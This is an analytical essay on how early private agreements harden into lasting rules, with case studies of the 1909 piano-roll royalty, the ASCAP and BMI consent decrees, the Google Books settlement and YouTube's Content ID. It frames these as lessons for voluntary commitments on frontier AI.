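# How early private agreements become lasting rules, and what this means for frontier AI

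## How a private agreement becomes a general rule

Companies that build a new technology often have to settle how people may use it, who gets paid and who bears the risk before any legislature does. They do so by ending lawsuits, selling licences, signing contracts with governments and making public promises. Many of these arrangements lapse, but a few become rules for people who had no part in making them. In 1909, after music publishers had signed exclusive contracts with a manufacturer of player pianos, the US Congress set a royalty of two cents for each mechanical copy of a song, a rate that did not change until 1978. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI on 29 September 2026. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that its steps will one day become law. Nobody knows yet whether the accord will matter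 in ten years. The question is what separates the agreements that last from those that lapse, and whether anyone can tell them apart while the terms are still easy to change.

### The kinds of agreement

A private agreement is a settlement, licence, contract or negotiated commitment whose terms the parties set themselves, without a legislature. The state can be one of those parties. The US government was a party to the bargains that shaped the Bell telephone system, two state attorneys general have reached agreements with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the US military buys AI under contract.

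A settlement ends a legal dispute without a judgment and binds only those who sign it. A licence is a right owner's permission to do something that would otherwise infringe that right, usually for a fee and on conditions. A consent decree is a settlement between a government and a company that a court enters as its own order, so a judge can punish a breach. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by companies, often made to a government, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The September accord is a voluntary commitment, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

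Several of the AI agreements concern copying. In the United States, whether a company needs permission to copy often depends on fair use, the copyright rule that allows some copying without permission. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of the work the copier took, and the effect on the work's market or value. No formula combines them, and a company learns whether its copying was fair use only after somebody has sued it. Paying for a licence can therefore seem safer even to a company that thinks it would win.

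Other agreements concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A promise about "frontier models" will therefore cover quite different products in three years, even if its wording stays the same.

### Why early choices persist

Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to shape which later choices are available or practical. Lock-in occurs when an arrangement persists because leaving it is too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists. Economists first developed both ideas in the study of technologies. W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and no driver cares which side of the road to use. Once one side gets ahead by chance, everyone else adopts it, and small payments to individual drivers will not get them to switch.

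Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people who choose in turn between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reproduces the payoffs from one version of the model, of which these are a part:

| Number of earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
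|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

The first person takes A because it is worth 10 and B is worth only 4. That choice makes A more valuable and leaves B unchanged, so the next person has, if anything, more reason to take A. Each person takes the option that is worth more at the time, but after ninety adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 if everyone had taken it.

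*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) describes a well-known real example. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters of his typewriter partly to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with that keyboard, and rival designs soon removed the jamming problem. But touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY. Employers then bought the machines that typists knew, and learners chose the keyboard that employers had. David traces the lock-in to three conditions: the parts of the system had to fit together, the system got cheaper per user as it spread, and the investment in skill was hard to undo. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keyboards more easily than typists could retrain, so the manufacturers adapted. The same happens in contracts, where the party that can adapt easily tends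 to adapt to the one that can't.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to institutions. He uses "path dependence" only for processes in which switching to a once plausible alternative becomes harder over time. He takes four causes from Arthur: high set-up costs, skills that people learn through use, gains from doing what others do, and people's wish to back the option they expect to win. Pierson thinks politics is more prone to path dependence than markets are, because competition rarely drives out bad institutions, politicians have short time horizons, and the designers of institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. People who gain power early can also use it to tilt the rules further in their favor.

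Both David and Pierson illustrate the process with a Pólya urn. Put one red ball and one blue ball in an urn, draw one at random, return it with another ball of the same colour, and repeat. Suppose that eight of the first ten draws come up red. The urn now holds nine red balls and three blue, and the expected long-run share of red is 9/12, or 75 per cent. To see why, let the urn hold *r* red balls out of *n*. The next draw is red with probability *r*/*n*, so the expected share of red after it is

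(*r*/*n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *r*/*n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r*/*n*.

On average, the share stays at 75 per cent, whether there is one more draw or a thousand. Individual urns that start this way typically end up about twelve percentage points above or below that, and blue finishes ahead in roughly one case in thirty.

Red leads only because it came up early. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from a half to two thirds, but once the urn holds a thousand balls, a draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Correcting the imbalance also takes more balls as the urn fills. After those ten draws, six extra blue balls would restore an even split, but with 750 red balls and 250 blue, it would take 500.

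The proportion of colours in this simple urn settles down, but it could settle at any value. David points to a theorem by Arthur and two co-authors on urns with stronger feedback, in which one colour ends up with practically all the balls. For example, if the chance of drawing a colour were proportional to the square of its number of balls, an urn with nine red balls and three blue would have a 90 per cent chance of giving red next, instead of 75.

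Competing contract templates spread in a similar way. If one of two standard licences for AI training data was used in eight of the first ten deals, the lawyer on the eleventh has good reasons to choose it, which the law professors Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner list in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (1996). Familiar wording costs less to draft and is less likely to contain errors, courts may already have ruled on it, and investors know how to price it. If other firms keep using it, there will also be more rulings on it and more lawyers with experience of it. The lawyer also risks less embarrassment if a standard clause fails than if a new one does. Kahan and Klausner hypothesise that a clause can stay standard after it has become obsolete, or even if it was a poor choice from the start, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

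More recent evidence comes from the market for leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already carry heavy debt. For *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman interviewed borrowers, investors and the banks that arrange the deals. When nobody could put a price on a small change to a clause, negotiators argued from what recent deals contained, and whoever wanted something different had to justify it. This resembles a Pólya urn in which the last few deals are the balls. The analogy is limited because a Pólya urn changes only through its own draws, while contract terms, as Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley stress in *Contractual Evolution*, also change in response to new laws, court rulings and economic shocks.

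### How terms reach people who never signed

A contract binds only its parties, but its terms can reach everyone else through four channels.

One is investment. Once companies have built payment systems, hired staff and set prices on the assumption that a term will hold, changing it wastes part of what they spent. Spain's railway track, for example, has a different width from France's, and the mismatch has cost more as Spain's economy has become more integrated with the rest of the European Union. Yet the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion has kept it in place, Puffert reports.

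Courts and regulators can also treat an agreement as the norm. A judge deciding what is reasonable will often look at what firms in the trade already do. Fair use is especially open to this because one of its factors is market harm. If enough companies pay for permission to copy, copyright owners can point to a market for permission and to the income they lose when others copy without paying.

Some organisations depend on the agreement for their income, such as those that collect royalties or audit compliance. Their staff have jobs to protect and usually know the subject better than anyone who might propose a change. Pierson cites the economic historian Douglass North's observation that where institutions reward piracy, people invest in becoming good pirates.

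Finally, a private agreement can become a general rule because it raises rivals' costs. Suppose a large AI company with 100 million users agrees to pay $10 million a year for a licence, and sellers then expect the same fee from everyone. The fee comes to ten cents per user for the large company but ten dollars per user for a newcomer with one million users. The large company may have disliked the fee when it signed, but it now has a reason to defend it.

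### How often lock-in does harm

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early choices have lasting effects but doubt that they often do avoidable harm. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three cases that writers on the subject often confuse. In the first, an early choice persists and is as good as any other. In the second, it turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people end up with a worse option even though a better one was available and somebody knew it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only this third, avoidable kind of error is a market failure, and that it occurs only under very restrictive conditions.

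Arthur's payoffs show why. Suppose that someone owns technology B and knows the whole table, and that each payoff holds for the next ten adopters. The owner can pay the first ten people 6 each to choose B over A, and the next ten 3 each, for a total of 90. B is then worth as much to an adopter as A, which still has no users. From the thirty-first adopter on, B is worth more, and the owner can charge ten people 3 each and the next ten 6 each, recovering the 90 by the fiftieth adopter. A lock-in that looked inevitable therefore doesn't happen when someone can profit from preventing it.

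The famous cases also look weaker on inspection. Puffert's survey of the dispute reports that claims of the rival Dvorak keyboard's dramatic superiority rested on dubious experiments, and that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put its advantage at two to six per cent. VHS video recorders, supposedly worse than Sony's Betamax, offered longer playing time, which buyers wanted. In a 2009 laboratory experiment described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of a market stuck with an inferior product.

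The critics have the stronger case on keyboards and video recorders, but their argument is weaker for rules than for products because it relies on an owner who can invest early and profit later. Pierson replies that nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital against the gains from a better one. British coal wagons support his point. Nineteenth-century regulation protected the collieries that owned the wagons by requiring railways to carry even antiquated ones at set rates or pay compensation. Puffert cites Peter Scott's finding that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. The small wagons survived until the state nationalised coal and the railways after the Second World War. Even this may not count as avoidable error by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, since Scott did not work out what changing the rules would have cost.

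A template written by a dominant company falls somewhere between a standard keyboard layout and a regulation. The company has money to spend on spreading it, but a template that is profitable for the company may not suit anyone else.

Puffert also replies that most of the cases proponents cite involve people who could not have known which option would prove better, and he thinks such cases matter even if nobody was at fault. This ignorance is worst while a technology is young. Half of the Collingridge dilemma is that a society can easily steer a technology early on but does not yet know where to steer it.

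### Four tests

An agreement can last for decades without doing harm, so the tests for whether it has become a general rule should measure its staying power and its reach, and leave its merits to a separate argument. There are four:

- The agreement has outlived its term or its first parties.
- It shapes the conduct of people who never signed it.
- Legislators, courts or the drafters of later contracts have taken it up.
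- Leaving it has become costly.

No single test shows that an agreement has become a general rule. A fifty-year lease between two firms may outlive the people who made it and affect nobody else. A clause that lawyers copy widely may reach thousands of companies and still vanish within a year if they lose nothing by dropping it. What people would lose is the hardest of the four things to judge, because it has to be estimated before anyone has abandoned the terms. Most AI agreements are too recent to have outlived their makers, so the useful evidence is who has copied the terms and what those people would lose by abandoning them.

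## Piano rolls, radio and the price of music

A player piano strikes its keys according to holes in a roll of paper, so a household with no pianist can still hear the latest song. Around 1900 American companies could make these rolls without paying songwriters, because a federal court had ruled in 1888 that a roll did not infringe the copyright in a song. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) reports from the case file that the composer had sued alongside a roll maker, the Automatic Music Paper Company, which had paid him for a licence in 1882. The court did not require its competitors to do the same.

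### Aeolian's contracts

After a merger that firm became the Aeolian Company, which in 1902 signed contracts with many of the leading American music publishers. The House Committee on Patents counted more than 80 of them in *The House Report on the Copyright Act of 1909* (1909). Aeolian got the exclusive right to make rolls of all the music a publisher controlled or might acquire, for at least 35 years and perhaps much longer. The courts did not yet recognise any such right, so Aeolian promised in return to have a test case brought before the Supreme Court. If the case failed, Aeolian would lose its legal fees, which the lawyer Nathan Burkan, writing on its behalf, put at $50,000 so far. If it succeeded, Aeolian could stop competitors from making rolls of much of the country's popular music.

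In the test case, the White-Smith Music Publishing Company sued Apollo, a seller of player pianos and rolls. The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in February 1908. It held that a copy of a composition had to be "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation", and that a perforated roll did not qualify. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted the result but thought anything that mechanically reproduces a tune ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should change the law if necessary.

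Congress was already rewriting the copyright statute. The House committee first planned to give composers full control over mechanical copies, but changed its mind during the hearings because the new right might have passed straight to Aeolian and created what the committee called a "mechanical-music trust". Another set of contracts already covered the possibility that Congress, rather than the Court, would create the right.

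The committee responded with a compulsory licence, a legal right to use a work without the owner's consent by paying a set fee. A composer could still keep a song off rolls and records altogether, but once the composer had let one company use it, any other company could do the same for two cents a copy. This made exclusive contracts nearly worthless, because Aeolian would open a song to its rivals by making a single roll of it.

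The danger may have been smaller than Congress thought. White-Smith's treasurer said that rival manufacturers had greatly exaggerated it, and Burkan pointed out that the contracts left out sound recordings and some popular songs. But Aeolian sent nobody to the hearings to make this case. Mostly IP History reports that about ten years later the Federal Trade Commission investigated the company over price-fixing and other antitrust claims and issued a cease-and-desist order.

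The industry negotiated the price. Harry Henn, a law professor, traced its history in a study printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). After the hearings of March 1908, Senator Smoot, who chaired the Senate's patents committee, suggested that the interested groups agree on a bill among themselves. Songwriters, piano manufacturers and record makers all accepted a universal royalty. The songwriters and piano manufacturers also accepted a flat two cents, but the record makers thought that too high for cheap records. Other bills proposed a tenth of the retail price or, five weeks before the Act passed, 5 per cent of the manufacturer's receipts. Two cents was then about 5 per cent of the manufacturer's price, so the choice between a percentage and a fixed sum can't have looked very important. The Senate passed the bill on 3 March 1909, and the President signed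 it the next day.

### Two cents for 68 years

The rate first rose on 1 January 1978, to 2.75 cents, or half a cent per minute for longer songs, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Mechanical License Royalty Rates*. Fair Trade Music International's *Mechanical rate*, a page from a group that campaigns for songwriters, puts the rise in consumer prices between 1909 and 1978 at more than seven-fold. If prices rose exactly seven-fold, the royalty that would have bought as much in 1978 as two cents did in 1909 was

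2 cents × 7 = 14 cents.

The new rate of 2.75 cents was about a fifth of that. Just before the increase, two cents bought what less than a third of a cent had bought in 1909. This is the loss on each copy. Songwriters' total income also depended on how many records people bought.

Two cents was in effect a ceiling, because a record company could always refuse a publisher's terms and use the statutory rate instead. They could still agree on less. Isabelle Marks, an industry witness, told Congress in 1947 that since about 1932 publishers had accepted 1¼ cents on a 35-cent record and got the full two cents only on records that cost 75 cents or more. The ceiling therefore did publishers little harm while records were cheap, and more as prices rose.

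Britain adopted a similar licence in 1911 but set the royalty at 5 per cent of the retail price, so the payment rose and fell with the price of records. It also let the Board of Trade, a government department, change the rate after seven years. In 1928 the rate went up to 6¼ per cent.

In the United States only Congress could change the figure, and by the 1920s several industries had reason to oppose a change. Henn's study for the Senate Judiciary Committee describes many bills to abolish or alter the licence, few of which got out of committee. Record makers said they could not survive without access to all music at a low, fixed cost. Radio stations and jukebox owners sided with them because some of the proposals would have made them pay each time they played a record.

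### Radio and the consent decrees

The right to perform a song in public is separate from the right to copy it, and songwriters and publishers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) in 1914 to collect fees for public performances. In 1925 a federal appeals court held that a broadcast counted as a public performance even though its listeners were not gathered in one place. ASCAP sold radio stations a blanket licence, which covered every song in its catalogue for a single fee. No station could have negotiated separately for each song it played, but a station that refused ASCAP's price lost the right to play most current popular music at once.

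The broadcasters prepared for a refusal by founding a rival, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), in 1939. When ASCAP demanded much higher fees for its next contracts, the networks and most stations stopped playing its songs on 1 January 1941. They played BMI's new catalogue instead, along with songs that were out of copyright, such as Stephen Foster's. ASCAP settled that autumn for far less than it had asked.

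Meanwhile the Justice Department had brought antitrust cases against both organisations, and it settled them with consent decrees in early 1941. ASCAP and BMI could go on pooling songs, but they had to treat similar customers alike. They could also no longer take exclusive rights from their members, so a songwriter could deal directly with a station.

The most important term came in 1950, two years after cinema owners won an antitrust case against ASCAP. An amended decree obliged ASCAP to license anyone who applied, and if the two sides could not agree on a fee, a federal court in New York would set a reasonable one. A settlement between the government and one organisation had created a price regulator for much of American music. A simpler decree replaced ASCAP's in 2001 but kept this "rate court". BMI's decree, which the parties had rewritten in 1966, gained a rate court in 1994.

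The Justice Department reviewed both decrees between 2014 and 2016 and made no changes. It began another review in 2019 under Makan Delrahim, the head of its antitrust division, who had started a programme to end outdated decrees. He closed that review in January 2021, again without changes.

BMI's broadcaster owners sold it to New Mountain Capital, a private-equity firm, in 2024, and the decree still applies under the new owner. In February 2025 the Copyright Office opened an inquiry into the growing number of organisations that license performances. Some of them, such as Global Music Rights, have no decree, so a songwriter who dislikes the rate court's prices can move to an organisation whose prices the court does not set.

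### How long copyright law took to catch up

The first terms for piano rolls and radio were set fairly quickly, but arguments about what they left out went on for decades. In *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* (2026), Rosenblatt and Singer tried to measure how long the whole process took for six ways of distributing music. They counted from when a format became a mass medium, which could be years after its invention, to the last court decision or statute that significantly changed the law for it. They ignored bills that failed.

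| Format | Mass medium from | Last significant change in US law | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1901 | 1971 | 70 |
| Radio | 1924 | 1995 | 71 |
| Home taping | 1966 | 1984 | 18 |
| Digital files | 1999 | 2011 | 12 |
| On-demand streaming | 2001 | 2018 | 17 |
| User-uploaded content | 2005 | 2013 | 8 |

Rosenblatt and Singer see a rough downward trend but warn against concluding much from so few cases. Another problem is that a format that arrived in 2005 has had only 21 years in which its law could change, so it could not have matched radio's 71 years.

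The times also depend on the end points chosen. The 70 years for records run to 1971, when Congress first gave copyright to the recordings themselves, as distinct from the songs on them. Counting only to the 1909 licence gives eight years, the same as the shortest time in the table. Counting only to the 1941 decrees gives 17 years for radio, the same as for streaming. By these end points, the law has not become faster.

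The long delay over recordings resulted partly from the earlier bargain. One dispute was whether recordings should come with a compulsory licence like the one for songs. The musicians' union feared that a fixed royalty would weaken its members' bargaining power with record companies. When Congress finally acted, it left out that licence, along with any duty on radio stations to pay for playing records, which had been the broadcasters' main objection. Unlike stations in most of the world, American AM and FM stations still pay nothing to performers or record companies for the recordings they play.

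### A useful licence at a bad price

Congress wrote the 1909 licence to defeat a private agreement, and it succeeded. The terms it chose, which also came out of a private negotiation, remained in force for generations after the threat had passed.

Many people think the licence itself served the public well. Noti-Victor, in *Copyright's Law of Dissemination*, argues that rules of this kind help new distributors enter markets where a few owners hold large catalogues. There is some support for this in figures from the mid-1950s, when the United States had about 1,000 recording companies, according to Henn, and even the smallest could record any song that another company had already released. The licence kept songs available but did not prevent concentration, as the seven largest companies still took 85 per cent of sales. Several other countries copied the licence, and Lind and Holz (2026), in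 *From Player Piano to Generative AI*, draw on the same history to recommend considering collective licences for AI training.

Critics of the licence object mainly to its price. In *2 is the loneliest number*, the music-policy writer Chris Castle argues that every American rate since 1909 has in some way referred back to the original two cents, because Congress in 1976 started from a figure that inflation had already eroded. Songwriters also complained for decades that the licence took away their bargaining power and that the royalties went first to publishers.

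These two views are compatible. The British version shows that a country could have open access without freezing the price. The mistake in 1909 was to set the price in a statute with no procedure for revising it.

Even with a procedure for revising it, a rate can go unchanged for years. The Copyright Royalty Judges, who now set the rate for five years at a time, left it at 9.1 cents from 2006 to 2022. Record companies and publishers then proposed to keep it there until 2027. The judges refused because the rate had been "static" for too long, according to a University of Oregon textbook. A revised settlement raised the rate to 12 cents in 2023, and yearly adjustments for inflation had brought it to 13.1 cents by 2026.

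The next round began in the same way. In the *Motion to Adopt Settlement of Statutory Royalty Rates and Terms* (2026), the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), two groups representing songwriters and artists, the three largest record companies and an association of independent labels asked the judges to extend the current terms to 2032 and apply them to the whole industry. The law allows this even if only some participants agree, but if another participant objects, the judges must find that the terms are a reasonable basis for a rate. Four participants on the copyright owners' side had declined to sign.

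The judges published the settlement for comment in July 2026. The Association of Independent Music Publishers urged them to accept it (AIMP 2026). The Songwriters Guild of America's *Phonorecords V Subpart B Comments of SGA and WC* objected that the formula would restart from 12 cents in 2028, although the signatories describe the inflation adjustments as continuing. Other objectors, whose filings The Trichordist collects, pointed out that some companies own both publishers and record labels and so are on both sides of the negotiation. In such a negotiation, the existing rate is easy to agree on.

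### The four tests

Aeolian's own contracts fail the tests. They might have governed American music for 35 years or more, but they depended on a right that the Supreme Court refused to recognise. Congress then granted that right, but with a condition that defeated the contracts.

The two-cent royalty that the trade groups settled on in 1908 passes all four tests. It outlived the player piano as a mass-market product and lasted almost as long as Aeolian, which went bankrupt in 1985. It bound every songwriter and record company in the country, though only a few representatives had agreed to it. Congress wrote it into law and later based the next rate on it. Leaving it was hard mainly for political reasons, since any increase would have reduced the income of the companies best organised to oppose one.

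The ASCAP and BMI decrees pass the first three tests easily. They began in 1941, and eighty years later they still set terms for stations and streaming services that had not existed then. When Congress reformed music licensing in 2018, it changed how judges are assigned to rate cases but kept the rate courts. The evidence on the fourth test is strong for businesses that buy music, which have built their budgets around the right to a licence at a reasonable fee, but weaker for songwriters, who can move to an organisation without a decree.

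A private agreement can become law and still not last. In 1989 the recording and electronics industries agreed in Athens that digital recorders would copy an original but would not copy that copy. Congress made this a legal requirement in 1992 and added a royalty on recorders and blank media. *The Past is Prologue* (Peters 2025) describes how a court held in 1999 that a portable music player fell outside the statute's definition of a recorder, and how listeners moved on to devices and services that the law didn't cover. The 1992 law applied to one kind of machine and mattered little once people stopped buying that machine. The 1909 licence, by contrast, carried over from paper rolls to vinyl because it applied to any part of an instrument that served to reproduce a song mechanically.

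## Google Books and YouTube's Content ID

Two American copyright disputes of the 2000s led to private schemes for paying copyright owners, and Congress passed no law on either. The disputes were over Google's scanning of library books and over television clips on YouTube, which Google bought in 2006. A judge rejected the scheme for books, but YouTube's scheme now generates almost seven million copyright claims a day.

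### The terms for books

In 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several large research libraries. By 2011 it had copied more than 12 million books, millions of them still in copyright, without asking the rights holders. Users could search the text and read short extracts called snippets. Authors and publishers sued in 2005, and Google's main defence was fair use.

The two sides filed a settlement in October 2008 and, after hundreds of objections, an amended version in November 2009. Judge Denny Chin described its terms in *The Authors Guild et al. v. Google Inc* (Chin 2011). The case was a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the settlement would bind nearly everyone who owned a US copyright in an affected book, unless they opted out.

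Google would pay $45 million for past scanning, or more if needed to give each owner who made a claim between $60 and $300 per book. At the minimum rate, $45 million would have covered 750,000 books. An owner who sued could normally expect at least $750 for a registered work, but only by defeating Google's fair use defence.

The deal also covered the future. Google could continue scanning, sell subscriptions to the whole database, sell online access to single books and place advertising beside their pages. It would keep a tenth of the revenue for its costs and pay out 70 per cent of the rest, so the owners' share was

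0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, or 63 per cent.

Google would pay $34.5 million to launch a Book Rights Registry, which would look for copyright owners and pay them. Authors and publishers would have equal numbers of seats on its board.

Under the deal, Google would need an owner's permission to display a book still in print. It could display and sell an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop. This rule mattered most for orphan books, whose owners nobody can find. Owners who did not opt out would also give up the right to sue over the future uses the deal allowed. The 2009 amendment left most of this in place but dropped foreign books unless they had been registered in the United States or published in Canada, Britain or Australia.

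### Why the judge refused

About 6,800 class members opted out, and most of the roughly 500 submissions to the court opposed the deal. The objectors included Amazon, Microsoft, France and Germany. The US Justice Department also raised concerns, and LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* (2011) notes that Chin agreed with most of them.

Chin accepted that the project would help readers, that the parties had negotiated in good faith and that the payments were reasonable, but he rejected the settlement in March 2011, mainly because it went far beyond the lawsuit. The authors had sued over scanning and snippets, but the deal would have let Google sell whole books. Google's own lawyer acknowledged that the company would not have tried to defend selling whole books without permission. People who never responded would have given Google a licence to use their work in future, whereas in most class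 settlements they lose only their claims for past harm. Chin thought that Congress should decide who looks after orphan books, although it had failed to pass bills on the subject in 2006 and 2008.

He also worried about competition. The deal was not formally exclusive, since owners could license the same books to Amazon, but no rival could license a book whose owner could not be found. To get Google's rights over these orphan books, a rival would have had to copy millions of them, wait for a class action against it and hope to settle on similar terms. Chin suggested that an opt-in settlement would answer many of the objections.

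The parties never agreed on one. The publishers settled privately with Google in 2012, and that settlement needed no judge's approval because it bound only those who signed it. The authors continued their suit. Chin ruled in 2013 that the scanning and the snippets were fair use, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2015. Its main reason was that the search tool gave people information about books and did not replace them.

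### What approval would have changed

Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, argue that approval of the settlement would have hurt Google's competitors in two ways. There would have been no 2015 fair use precedent, and the Registry would have been evidence of a working market for permission, which counts against fair use. Another company that wanted to build a book search would probably have had to pay publishers and cover the cost of finding them, while Google would have had the Registry to find them. Lemley and Noti-Victor treat this as an example of raising rivals' costs, but concede that Google also had an ordinary reason to settle, since losing would have meant enormous damages.

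Mark Lemley had earlier argued the other side as Google's lawyer in the case, writing an antitrust assessment in favour of the settlement, as the 2025 article discloses. The legal scholars Einer Elhauge and Marina Lao also thought the deal was good for competition, while Randal Picker warned that it could create a monopoly over orphan books. The case for the deal is that no company could safely sell orphan books, so one seller would have been better than none. Readers would also have got up to 20 per cent of each scanned book free, whereas under the fair use ruling they get only snippets.

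The two sides are partly talking about different products. The refusal was probably better for searching books, because other companies can now rely on the 2015 ruling without buying a licence. It was probably worse for reading out-of-print books, because Google's win on snippets gave nobody the right to sell the full text. Lemley's two positions also rest on different comparisons. In 2009 the alternative to settling was a lawsuit Google might lose, but by 2025 Google had won it.

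The ruling made competition in book search possible, but that competition has been limited. Lemley and Noti-Victor attribute this partly to Google's continued dominance of search. The ruling has mattered more outside book search. AI companies rely on it to argue that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, and they would not have it if the court had approved the settlement.

### How Content ID works

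Content ID is YouTube's automated system for finding copyrighted material in the videos that people upload. YouTube's *How Content ID works* explains that only owners with exclusive rights to a large body of frequently uploaded material can use it. For them, the process has five steps:

1. The owner gives YouTube a reference file, such as a song or a film, states in which countries it holds the rights and chooses what should happen to matching videos in each.
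2. YouTube's software turns the file into a digital fingerprint and compares every new upload with its database. For music it looks first for the same recording and then for the same melody, which can catch cover versions.
3. A match creates a claim, and the owner's choice takes effect automatically. YouTube blocks the video, runs advertisements on it and pays the owner, or leaves it alone and gives the owner its viewing figures. If there are advertisements, the uploader sometimes gets a share.
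4. The uploader can dispute the claim. The owner then has 30 days to withdraw or confirm it, and the claim lapses if the owner does nothing. YouTube holds the advertising money in the meantime.
5. If the owner confirms the claim, the uploader can appeal. The owner then has seven days to give up or send a formal legal notice to take the video down. An uploader who contests that notice gets the video back unless the owner goes to court.

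Content ID detects similarity but cannot weigh the four fair use factors, so a critic who quotes a film may receive the same claim as somebody who reposts it. Normally, a person considers whether the use is fair only if the uploader disputes the claim.

### The Viacom lawsuit

Viacom, which owned MTV and the Paramount film studio, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007 over thousands of clips from programmes such as *South Park*. YouTube relied on a safe harbour in US law, which protects a website from liability for what its users upload if it meets certain conditions, such as removing infringing material once it learns of it. Judge Louis Stanton ruled for YouTube in 2010. According to Publishers Weekly's *Google Viacom Settle YouTube Copyright Suit*, he pointed out that when Viacom complained about some 100,000 videos in a single notice, YouTube removed almost all of them by the next business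 day.

An appeals court revived the case in 2012 because a jury could have found that YouTube knew about particular infringing clips. Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013. Viacom said it would appeal, but the companies settled in March 2014, days before the hearing. They did not disclose the terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Viacom Settles $1B Copyright Suit Against Google Over YouTube Videos* (2014). Firstpost's *Google, Viacom settle landmark YouTube lawsuit* (2014) reports that a person close to the matter told reporters the settlement involved no payment.

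YouTube introduced Content ID within months of the lawsuit, before the settlement. The trade site VideoNuze thought that YouTube would eventually have become friendlier to copyright owners anyway, but that the suit made it move faster. The suit also helped establish Content ID as good enough. In 2010 Viacom said that it would not pursue YouTube over anything after May 2008, when Content ID was running. Complete Music Update's *Viacom’s YouTube action relates only to pre-2008 infringement* (2010) concluded from this that YouTube would not have to change how it operated even if Viacom won. No court had said that competitors needed a system like Content ID, but the article also concluded that nervous ones could feel safer if they copied it.

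### Payouts and disputes

YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The claims came from 4,454 copyright owners and made up more than 99 per cent of all copyright actions on the site. For more than 90 per cent of claims, the owners chose to collect advertising revenue rather than block or track the video. By December 2024, Content ID had paid copyright owners over $12 billion since its launch. The total was over $9 billion two years earlier, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which implies payments of roughly $1.5 billion a year.

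Uploaders disputed only 0.51 per cent of the 2025 claims, but that was 12.8 million disputes, and they won 67 per cent of them, or about 8.7 million. Not all of these claims were mistakes, because an uploader also wins if the owner fails to reply in time. The low dispute rate doesn't show that the other claims were correct, since some uploaders may not care about the small sums involved and others may fear the penalty on their channel if they lose at the final stage. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the owner had to sue or give up, and owners sued over fewer than 1 per cent of those, so 2.5 billion claims led to about a hundred lawsuits at most.

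### Article 17

Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive requires more of large platforms than the American safe harbour does. It treats a platform as the publisher of what its users upload, so the platform needs the copyright owners' permission. A platform without permission can avoid liability only if it has made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified. It must also promptly remove works that owners complain about and try to stop people from uploading them again.

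The European Commission's first draft of the directive, in 2016, gave content recognition technology as an example of a suitable measure. YouTube had by then run such a system, Content ID, for about nine years. The final text mentions neither Content ID nor content recognition technology, but a platform with millions of uploads could hardly comply without similar software. YouTube's system had shown legislators that automatic filtering was practical, though the resemblance does not prove that they copied it.

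Legislators tried to protect newcomers. Platforms less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million do not have to block works in advance, although those with more than five million monthly visitors must try to stop repeat uploads. The European Commission's *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024) found little evidence that this exemption helps. Only one of the 23 governments that replied knew of a platform that qualified, and no platform answered the consultation.

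### Who had to approve

Google needed a judge's approval for its book scheme because it wanted rights from people who had never agreed to give them. A class settlement can bind such people only if a court finds it "fair, adequate, and reasonable". Courts approve many class settlements. The 2025 settlement between authors and the AI developer Anthropic avoided Judge Chin's main objection by releasing only claims about past copying.

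Content ID never had to pass that test. YouTube built it, copyright owners who wanted it applied to join, and uploaders accepted it along with the rest of YouTube's terms. It was opt-in for copyright owners, as Chin recommended for books, so owners who ignored it lost nothing. Uploaders had the most reason to object, but no procedure gave them a hearing. A judge might well have approved Content ID, but nobody outside the companies had to examine it before it spread.

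### The four tests

The Google Books settlement fails all four tests because it never took effect. The ruling that followed its rejection has affected far more companies than the settlement would have bound.

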